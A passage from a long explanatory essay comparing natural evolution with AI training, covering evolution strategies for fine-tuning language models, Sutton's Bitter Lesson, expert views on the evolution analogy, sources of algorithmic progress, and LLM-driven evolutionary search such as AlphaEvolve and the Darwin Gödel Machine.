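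Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied to Yudkowsky that the anchors are more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. Engineers will probably find a method that takes less compute than rerunning evolution, so the compute for a rerun is roughly the most they should need. Shulman makes a similar point in his slides. People managed fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission more easily than evolution could have, so the difficulty of a problem for evolution is a reasonable upper limit on its difficulty for us.

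This is a good reply to the objection that evolution's computation is the wrong amount, since a ceiling doesn't have to be close to the true figure. But 10^41 FLOP is not a strict ceiling, because it leaves out the environment and counts only a single run of a history that we know succeeded. If only one planet in a million with early nervous systems goes on to produce human-level intelligence, an engineer should expect to need a million runs, or 10^47 FLOP. If the odds are one in 10^1000, no computer could ever repeat the search, however efficiently it ran.

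The upper bound from evolution is most trustworthy for the development that several lineages completed, from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow or an octopus. We know of only one lineage that went from there to human intelligence, and observers would find that success in their own history however unlikely it was.

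## How well do evolutionary methods train neural networks at scale?

Programmers can evolve a neural network by mutating its weights directly, without simulating animals or the world they live in. The best-studied method is the evolution strategy introduced earlier, which moves a network toward its best-scoring altered copies. Since 2025, researchers have used it to improve language models with billions of weights while testing only 30 copies at a time, even though simple mathematics suggests that the method should become hopeless as networks grow.

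### The update and its noise

Suppose a network has d weights, written as a list θ. In each round, the computer makes N copies and gives copy i the weights θ + σεᵢ. Here εᵢ is a list of d independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy attempts the task and gets a score. The computer rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives Zᵢ, and then updates the original:

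new θ = θ + (α/N) × sum of Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size. The sum adds the noise from high-scoring copies and subtracts the noise from low-scoring ones. The computer then throws the copies away and starts again.

To see why this estimates a gradient, take a network with two weights, whose score rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 4 for each unit of the second. A copy whose weights are shifted by σε₁ and σε₂ scores 3σε₁ + 4σε₂ more than the original. Multiplying this difference by ε₁ and averaging over many copies gives 3σ, because ε₁² averages 1 and the second term averages 0 when ε₁ and ε₂ are independent. Multiplying by ε₂ gives 4σ. The averages recover both slopes, up to the constant factor σ, without using the network's equations. If the score has jumps, as when an answer is either right or wrong, the method follows the slope of the score averaged over the noise.

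With a limited number of copies, the averages are inexact. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the update into a useful part along the gradient and a useless part at right angles to it. On a smooth slope, the useful part has an average length of α, however many copies there are. The useless part has a length of about α√(d/N), because each copy's noise points almost entirely sideways and averaging N independent sideways movements shrinks them only by a factor of √N. The alignment of the update with the gradient, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore about

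√(N / (N + d))

or roughly √(N/d) when there are far more weights than copies. For 30 copies and a billion weights, the alignment is about 0.0002, an angle of 89.99 degrees. Raising it to 0.5 would take some 330 million copies. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the network's equations, calculates the exact gradient on the same data for about three times the cost of running the network once.

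### Early results

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning on Atari games and simulated walking. It taught a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. It needed three to ten times as much play as policy-gradient methods, but partly made up for this by being easy to divide among many machines. If every machine has the random seeds that generate the noise, the machines have to exchange only one score per copy of the network, whereas machines that share gradients exchange a number for every weight.

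Later that year Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber trained networks with up to about four million weights using a genetic algorithm, which repeats mutation and selection without estimating a gradient. It beat gradient methods on some Atari games, but picking the best of many random networks occasionally did too, which suggests that those games were easier than they looked.

Also in 2017, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley found that an evolution strategy with a large enough population could perform nearly as well as ordinary gradient descent on a network with three million weights. Populations in this early work ranged from about a thousand to hundreds of thousands. Few people expected the method to work on language models, which have about a thousand times as many weights.

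### Thirty copies for billions of weights

In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the better ones more likely.

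In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) replaced reinforcement learning with an evolution strategy that altered every weight in the model, using only 30 copies per round. Each copy always gave its most probable answer, so differences in score came from the weights rather than from random sampling. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

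| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolution run, so careless tuning is not an obvious explanation for evolution's advantage. But the size of that advantage seems to depend on the set-up. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the methods on a newer Qwen model with four billion weights. The evolution strategy reached 78.6% on Countdown and GRPO 74.5%, and on three other tasks the evolution strategy led by between 1.5 and 5.2 percentage points. The methods are better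 described as roughly equal at this kind of fine-tuning, which is still remarkable because the evolution strategy never calculates a gradient.

### A million copies

Using a much larger population is difficult because each copy normally needs its own random number for every weight. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that needs far fewer. A network stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary noise takes 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can instead draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and multiply each cell's row number by its column number to get the cell's noise. A single copy's noise then has a very restricted pattern, but the sum over many copies does not. With large populations, EGGROLL made training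 billion-weight models about a hundred times faster, and it ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it.

A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35% on Countdown after fine-tuning with EGGROLL, compared with 23% after fine-tuning with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. The model was an RWKV, a recurrent design that needs little memory for each text, so one processor could generate 1,024 answers in parallel under EGGROLL and only 64 under GRPO. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed similarly.

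Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small language model without gradient descent. All its weights were 8-bit integers, which backpropagation handles badly because it relies on tiny, continuous adjustments. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 copies while keeping the amount of text per step the same. A population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. The best run had a prediction error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step.

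The largest population took about 180 times as many processor hours as the transformer. The comparison is also between two different network designs, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent rather than Adam or another optimiser that developers normally use for language models. Neither network had learned much. In 1951 Claude Shannon calculated that someone who predicts each letter of English from only the previous one has about 3.3 to 3.6 bits of uncertainty. The text in this experiment also had capitals and punctuation, which make it harder to predict, but a network at 3.40 bits is still far from writing fluently.

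A September 2026 analysis of the method, Kaya and Hashemi's *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out how much accuracy the cheaper noise sacrifices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns on a smooth slope, the average squared error of the estimate is

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)) / N

times the squared length of the gradient. Ordinary noise gives only mn + 1 in the numerator. For the matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the difference is 0.098%, so EGGROLL's shortcut is almost free, but it doesn't reduce the basic cost of having mn weights.

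Kaya and Hashemi also constructed a landscape on which EGGROLL's average update pushes the weights away from a peak. This can't happen if the landscape is a quadratic curve over the distance the noise covers, so it is mainly a risk when the noise is large. EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once adding the noise and once subtracting it. Kaya and Hashemi instead test each direction once and compare the score with the other copies' average, which leaves time for twice as many directions. Accuracy rose significantly in 11 of 14 fine-tuning comparisons that gave both versions equal time. With an eight-billion-weight model, the gain was 14.1 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

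### Coverage of possible solutions

When a program can check answers, a model can try the same problem many times, and one success is enough. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it within 128 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 12%, although accuracy on a single attempt drops by only 0.9 percentage points.

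*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two kinds of fine-tuning by this measure on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the two usually scored about the same with two attempts, and the evolution strategy scored higher with more. With enough attempts, the original Qwen 2.5 models outscored the versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but not those fine-tuned by evolution. Hayes and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that have already earned rewards, so other correct answers become rare. An evolution strategy instead favours weights that still score well after random changes. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues used publicly available versions that other teams had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, so the training may have differed in other ways too.

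The advantage is also smaller in some other tests. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for the same conclusion, but on four benchmarks that a small model had not trained on, GRPO averaged 45.6% with one attempt and the evolution strategy averaged 44.0%. With 32 attempts, GRPO averaged 89.0%, the evolution strategy 89.3% and the original model 89.6%. Evolution strategies may preserve variety better, but it is too early to say that they generally do.

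### Why thirty copies can be enough

The alignment formula is correct, yet 30 copies work. The explanation is that alignment measures how much of the movement is wasted, and wasted movement doesn't have to do any harm. In a simplified version of the model that Dailey and colleagues use, the average gain from one step is

α × slope − (α²/2N) × total curvature

where the total curvature adds up how sharply the score falls away in each of the d directions. The number of weights matters only if the extra directions are curved.

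As an invented example, suppose a network has a billion weights, the slope is 1, the step size is 0.0005 and the population is 30. If every direction has a curvature of 1, a step gains 0.0005 from the slope but loses about 4 to the curvature. To make any progress, the programmer would have to raise the population to at least 250,000 or make the steps more than 8,000 times smaller. If only 1,000 directions are curved and the rest are flat, the step is just as poorly aligned with the slope, but it loses only about 0.000004 and keeps almost all of its gain.

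Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles and measured the gain per step at different population sizes. The gain stopped growing at about 30 copies of the model, although by their formula an update from that many copies moves 15,000 units perpendicular to the gradient for every unit along it.

They also found that later in training, all 30 copies usually scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving, a result that gave their paper its title. This happens because random noise in so many dimensions has nearly the same length each time. Curvature therefore lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the differences between the scores still reflect the slope. With their settings, the averaged update is about 11 times shorter than the noise in any one copy, so curvature lowers the score only about 1/120 as much. Reducing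 the noise produced more copies that beat the original but slowed learning, because the differences between copies became too small to distinguish from random roughness in the scores.

Natural selection could not use such copies in the same way, because a population that replaced the original with the best copy would get worse. The evolution strategy compares the copies and moves the original by a short step, which differs from the change made in any of them. Moving the original a short distance toward the best copy also worked, but not as well as averaging across the copies.

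Fine-tuning can work with fewer than 30 copies per round. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved several models with only two after they stopped rescaling the scores. Rescaling two different scores always gives +1 and −1, so a tiny difference due to chance moves the weights as far as a real one.

### Do only a few directions matter?

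This explanation requires most directions around a pretrained model to be nearly flat. Evidence for this existed before anyone fine-tuned language models by evolution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a small number of random directions. On one test of recognising paraphrases, adjusting 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of adjusting every weight.

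In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the number of directions with significant curvature doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the model. This would also explain why scores often rise early in training and then fall. The model improves quickly along the few steep directions, then random drift along the many slightly curved ones gradually makes it worse. In models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, they found that small populations continued to include improved copies as the models got larger. That fits the hypothesis, but they did not measure the curvature itself.

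Hoy and colleagues provide a more direct test. In flat directions, an evolution strategy is just a random walk, and after T steps it should have moved the weights a distance of

α√(Td/N)

With the settings Hoy and colleagues used (α = 0.00075, 100 steps, four billion weights and 30 copies), the predicted distance is about 87. The actual distance after training on Countdown was 87.3. GRPO reached nearly the same accuracy after moving the weights only 1.0. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the two final models in various proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply. Almost all the evolution strategy's movement was therefore irrelevant to the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) similarly traced the benefits of one evolution run to a small fraction of the weight changes.

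Changes that are irrelevant to one task can still harm performance on others. After Hoy and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train the model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it rose slightly, to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose with the evolution strategy and fell with GRPO. Longer evolution runs made the model lose more of its performance on the earlier tasks.

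### Good solutions near pretrained weights

A second explanation is that improved models are common near a large pretrained one. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a single random change to all the weights improved a model's score on a task. Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, improvements were more frequent in larger models. Most of the improved models were better at one task but worse at others.

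Gan and Isola then tried fine-tuning by random guessing alone. In one test, they made 5,000 random changes to a model and kept the best-scoring versions. In their main comparison, they let the 50 best versions vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation. However, the vote requires running 50 models for every question, and some of the reinforcement learning results used for comparison came from a single answer. They also found that part of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers, so the scores overstate how common good reasoning is near the original weights.

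To find out where these nearby solutions come from, they trained a small network to continue curves and then made 1,000 random changes to it. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect, and no good solution was nearby. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the changed networks produced many different continuations, including good ones for a straight line. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was already almost perfect at them. The useful nearby solutions therefore seem to come from varied pretraining.

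*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on GSM8K and on nine other behaviours. It concludes that random search can find a behaviour when a wide region of weights produces it, but not when the region is narrow, so not every ability is easy to find in a large pretrained model.

The abundance of nearby solutions explains early fine-tuning better than the later stages. In experiments by Dailey and colleagues, many copies beat the original at first, but almost none did once the easy gains had been made. Progress then depended on averaging and on most directions being flat.

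### From scratch, or from a trained model?

The successes with billions of weights all started from models that gradient descent had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing. This pretraining appears to create many of the conditions that let small populations work, so the results are good evidence that mutation and scoring can refine a capable network, but much weaker evidence that they could produce one from random weights.

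Pretraining is not always necessary. Dailey and colleagues also trained a network from random weights to recognise handwritten digits, using only 16 copies per round. It too kept improving while its copies scored worse than it did. But that network had only 60,000 weights, and digit recognition is one of the easiest standard tasks.

Sarkar and colleagues' integer model is more relevant to training a language model from scratch, and it benefited from a very large population. If it had about five million weights, which is plausible for its dimensions, a million copies would give an alignment of about 0.4. A model with a billion weights would need about 200 million copies for the same alignment. It might need far fewer if most directions are also flat during pretraining, but the evidence for flatness comes mainly from models that have already been pretrained.

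Gradient descent also has less of an advantage in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a whole answer often receives a single score, so an evolution strategy loses little information by reducing the answer to a score. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word at every position, and backpropagation turns each mistake into a separate correction for every weight. An evolution strategy compresses all those mistakes into one number per copy of the network. That may be acceptable for an integer network or a score with no useful gradient, but in ordinary pretraining it discards most of what the network could learn from the text.

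## Are today's AI systems evidence that simple algorithms suffice?

The leading AI systems of 2026 learn mostly by gradient descent, not by blind mutation, but their training is also simple and repetitive. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be scored. Andrej Karpathy, whose Pong-playing network appeared earlier, has written a program that pretrains a small language model in about 600 lines of code, not counting the library that does the mathematics.

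The recipe's most striking results are in mathematics. In July 2025, language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked at once, shared their findings and reached the solution in about 88 hours. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October.

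### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods like this tend to work best. He describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from a more general method that uses much more computation. Because the price of computation keeps falling, methods that can use more of it gain an advantage over time.

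The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs succeeded in the same way 20 years later, but also learned by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and that researchers should build in only the means of discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

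The scaling hypothesis is the more specific claim that a large enough neural network, trained with a simple objective on enough varied data, will develop general abilities that nobody designed. Gwern Branwen defended it at length in 2020, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls him one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models.

Sutton's lesson holds only for general methods that improve at a useful rate as computation grows. Universal search, which runs every possible program, is as general as a method can be and can use any amount of computation, but no plausible fall in the price of computation will make it practical for hard problems. Sutton accepts this, saying in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation.

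Sutton's examples are also all successes, but a fair test would include the general methods that researchers scaled up without result. Even his successes kept some built-in knowledge. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

### What people supply

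The program that trains a language model may be short, but it uses an enormous amount of text. Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need about a million years to read that much. People who were already intelligent wrote the text, whereas natural selection had nothing comparable to copy. The text contains explanations, proofs and working programs, so the network didn't have to discover arithmetic or the idea of an experiment for itself.

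DeepMind's AlphaZero is a cleaner test of learning without human examples. In 2017 it learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and became stronger than the best existing programs. But each game has a clear winner and a few exact rules that a computer can simulate millions of times, and AlphaZero did not have to discover those rules for itself.

People also designed the network. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets a network draw on any earlier part of a text when it predicts the next token. Making the design practical took further inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the original transformer could in principle handle texts of any length, but needed so much memory for long ones that the processors sat almost idle. A 2019 design solved the memory problem but performed somewhat worse,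 and later designs recovered most of the lost performance.

These inventions come from an outer loop in which researchers try many ideas and keep the ones that work. The failed ideas don't appear in the 600 lines. In his interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Patel cites public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend 5 to 6 billion dollars a year on experiments, separately from the cost of serving users. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, adds that AI companies have teams that produce new training problems, often with the next model's tests in mind. Researchers choose experiments based on what they expect to learn, so this outer loop has foresight, and a short recipe can be the product of a long, intelligent search.

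Sutton regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They succeeded because they used far more computation than earlier systems. But they get their knowledge from people, and the internet is finite, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back. He estimates that skilled use of language makes up about a quarter of intelligence. He rejects generating more training text by computer, because the world is vastly more complex than any simulation of it. He also complains that the weights of a deployed language model never change, so it stops learning when it starts to act.

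In his interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience instead of an alternative to it. A model that already gets some answers right has successes for reinforcement learning to build on. Sutton answered that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but that in practice they became attached to it and lost to people who didn't.

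The results of 2026 so far support Patel's side. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem went well beyond any proof in their training text. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check each step of a proof. Sutton had already distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where a learner has to find out what its actions do.

Sutton's alternative isn't simpler than today's algorithms, either. The system would have to learn a separate step size for every weight, and it would keep adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training has random weights only at the start, and Sutton thinks the variety they provide gets used up. His algorithm, continual backprop, restores that variety, and gradient descent then tests the new units. Mutation similarly restores the heritable variation that selection uses up in a population. Sutton and his former student Khurram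 Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, but they have yet to show that their approach can match language models.

### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

Whether we can learn anything about evolution from language models depends on which process in AI we compare with it, and experts disagree.

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
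|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Later reinforcement learning |
| Sutskever | Pretraining, in part | Pretraining, in part |
| Steven Byrnes | People writing the learning algorithm | Training |
| Quintin Pope | Nothing with the same structure | Training |

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra runs within minutes of birth, so most of that ability must be built in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which gives it a lot of knowledge and some intelligence as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Karpathy says the results are more like ghosts than animals.

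Patel objected that evolution does not pass on much knowledge. It has to work through the genome, which can't store the strength of every connection in a brain, so it provides something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge. He put the genome at three gigabytes, but it is about a quarter of that size, which strengthens his point.

Karpathy largely agreed, but said that during pretraining the network both stores facts and develops internal procedures for picking up patterns from whatever it is reading. Researchers call this second ability in-context learning. For example, a suitably trained network can read several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, work out the line and continue it, all without changing its weights. Karpathy would like to remove much of the stored knowledge and keep these procedures, which he calls a "cognitive core".

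Pretraining is an example of an outer loop that produces an inner learner, like the networks in the T-shaped maze. Nobody wrote the inner learner's procedures. But the outer loop calculates a gradient from trillions of examples, so pretraining is evidence about what simple learning rules can find with a lot of feedback, not about what blind selection can find.

Karpathy also thinks people hardly use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks, as opposed to skills such as throwing a ball. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming that people do use it helps him predict their behaviour. Both offer little evidence beyond personal impressions.

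Sutskever is more interested in what evolution gave humans that pretraining may not give models. He describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions are part of a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. In much of today's reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score for all of them.

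On this view, evolution hard-coded part of the human value function. Sutskever thinks emotions are useful in so many situations because they are relatively simple. He says a learner without a value function can do anything that a learner with one can, only more slowly. A built-in value function therefore saves iterations.

Sutskever thinks the larger problem is that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He infers that humans have a better learning algorithm, not just better built-in knowledge.

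If he is right, evolution found a fairly compact algorithm that is much better than gradient descent on text. The inference isn't secure, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and most people learn it through years of lessons that teachers have refined over centuries. The argument is strongest as an explanation of why people need so little data, and it doesn't show that models can't reach the same abilities with more data.

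The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution is the wrong analogy for how people will create general AI. In his view, the genome corresponds to the code of a learning algorithm, and people will write that code. An automated search may tune some of the algorithm's settings, but he expects that it won't discover the whole algorithm, partly because testing each candidate means letting it learn for a long time. Byrnes also doubts that such a search could supply enough design information to build a complicated learner that nobody understands.

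A rough calculation supports him on blind selection. If each candidate needs a month of training and engineers test 1,000 at a time, picking the best gives them at most about 10 bits of information a month. At that rate, specifying a kilobyte of design would take more than 60 years, though recombining good candidates could shorten this.

In-context learning is the best reply to Byrnes, because an outer loop produced a learner that people still don't fully understand. Another reply is the learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered automatically. Both outer loops followed gradients, which supply far more information than selecting the best candidate does. Byrnes can still point out that in-context learning loses what it has learned when the text ends, and that people wrote the algorithm that changes the weights. He has been right about how the leading systems were developed, though language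 models now write much of the code too, so the designer with foresight need not be human.

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope made a different objection to the analogy. Evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through genes, and nearly everything an individual learned in its lifetime was lost when it died. Once humans became good at teaching one another, much less of that learning was lost and their abilities rose sharply. Pope argues that AI training adjusts the network directly and keeps the result, so there is no similar loss to prevent and no reason to expect a similar jump in abilities.

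If Pope is right, estimates of the computation in all of evolution's nervous systems are even less informative about AI, because most of that computation went into learning that was not passed on. But he overstates the contrast. A deployed model with fixed weights also discards most of what it works out, which is Sutton's complaint. Copies of a model that save notes for one another, or that learn permanently during deployment, would avoid some of that waste. Researchers who choose between training methods also act as a second level of optimisation, as evolution did, though they can see inside the lower level and evolution could not.

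### Can more computation make up for a worse algorithm?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared how the transformer and an older design improve with scale. The older design is the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a running summary in its memory. They trained networks of each kind with up to about 20 or 30 million weights, and fitted the prediction error L to the computation C, in FLOP:

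L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. With a larger α, the rest of the error shrinks faster as computation grows. The last column follows from α.

| Design | A | α | Extra computation that halves the removable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | About 31,000 times |
| Transformer with early components | 74.9 | 0.089 | About 2,400 times |
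| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | About 1,700 times |

More computation makes up for a worse algorithm in these experiments, but the multiple needed grows with scale. Each time a transformer's computation increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase about 24-fold to match the transformer's error. At the easier of two error levels that Gundlach and colleagues compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at the harder one it needed 29 times as much. They extrapolate that the factor was about 77 at the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2017.

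Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tested the best-known improvements on small models and found that most made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a factor of 3,360. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of text contributed 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

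Both changes matter more at larger scales. That supports Sutton's advice to look for algorithms that make good use of computation, but it counts against the idea that iterations alone will be enough. It also creates a problem for the researchers' outer loop. A method that is better at large scale may look no better, or even worse, in a small test, so a laboratory that keeps whatever wins small tests may discard it. Javed makes a similar point when he says that the field is stuck in a local minimum, where a new approach will almost certainly perform worse before it performs better. Unlike natural selection, researchers can predict this temporary loss and choose to accept it.

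The exact factors are uncertain because they are extrapolated from roughly 10^17 FLOP to 10^22. If the difference between the two values of α were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, instead of 3,360. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap.

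Patel and Han (2026) give a rival account in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient, compared with only 3.7 times for the newer recipes. The best recent collections keep only the pages that a second program predicts will improve a model.

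The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they don't measure the switch to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues consider the most important change. Both studies find that later changes to the transformer brought modest gains at small scale. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also treats the two explanations as compatible. Patel and Han add that their measure doesn't capture the main benefit of many inventions, which was to stop very large training runs from failing. They suspect that carefully selecting text matters less for large models, because these have room to absorb poor text along with the good.

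If better text explains much of the progress, the training algorithm accounts for less of it, because people, and programs that people built, chose that text.

### When a language model proposes the mutations

A trained language model can replace blind mutation in an evolutionary loop. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. The user supplies a program to improve and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve selects some of its earlier programs and prompts a language model to modify them, including their scores in the prompt. It runs and scores each new program, then stores the good and unusual ones for later rounds.

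AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Its faster method for one calculation cut training time by 1% for Google's Gemini models, which were also proposing the changes in AlphaEvolve.

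The results got worse when the developers removed the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model, so both parts contributed. Because a language model was trained on a great deal of code, its changes tend to run and serve some purpose, unlike most random changes. Selection therefore explains less of the result, as Godfrey-Smith said of variation biased in a useful direction.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in the same month, applies the loop to the agent that makes the changes. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Each agent is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits that code to make a new agent, which then attempts a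 set of programming problems. Every agent that still works goes into an archive as a possible parent for later rounds.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test. The language model never changed, so the gains came from better ways of using it, such as comparing several attempts and using more precise file-editing tools. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so the archive helped the search cross fitness valleys. A version that always built on the latest agent did much worse.

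Selecting agents by their own scores has a weakness that evolution shares: the agent that scores best today may not have the best descendants. Schmidhuber's group addressed this in October 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from the scores of all its descendants. Lo and Zhao mention two successors from 2026: AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, and a system in which several agents improve themselves together.

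These systems copy, vary and filter as natural selection does, but much less blindly. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether a blind loop would be fast enough. It does suggest that a simple loop becomes far more powerful when something intelligent proposes the changes.

### How much faster is directed search?

Lo and Zhao put numbers on the difference in a deliberately simple model. Each generation, every member of a population takes one of two actions. The environment makes one action succeed, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. A lineage that always took the same action would eventually die out. Its best long-run policy is to divide its members in proportion to each action's chance of success. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage takes it, the growth lost per generation is

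p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao start with a population adapted to p = 0.4 and change p to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. They then count the generations until the population has eliminated 99% of the lost growth.

| Mechanism | What happens to the poorly adapted majority | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Its behaviour stays fixed, and the rare lineage slowly outgrows it | 145 |
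| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the result | 22 |
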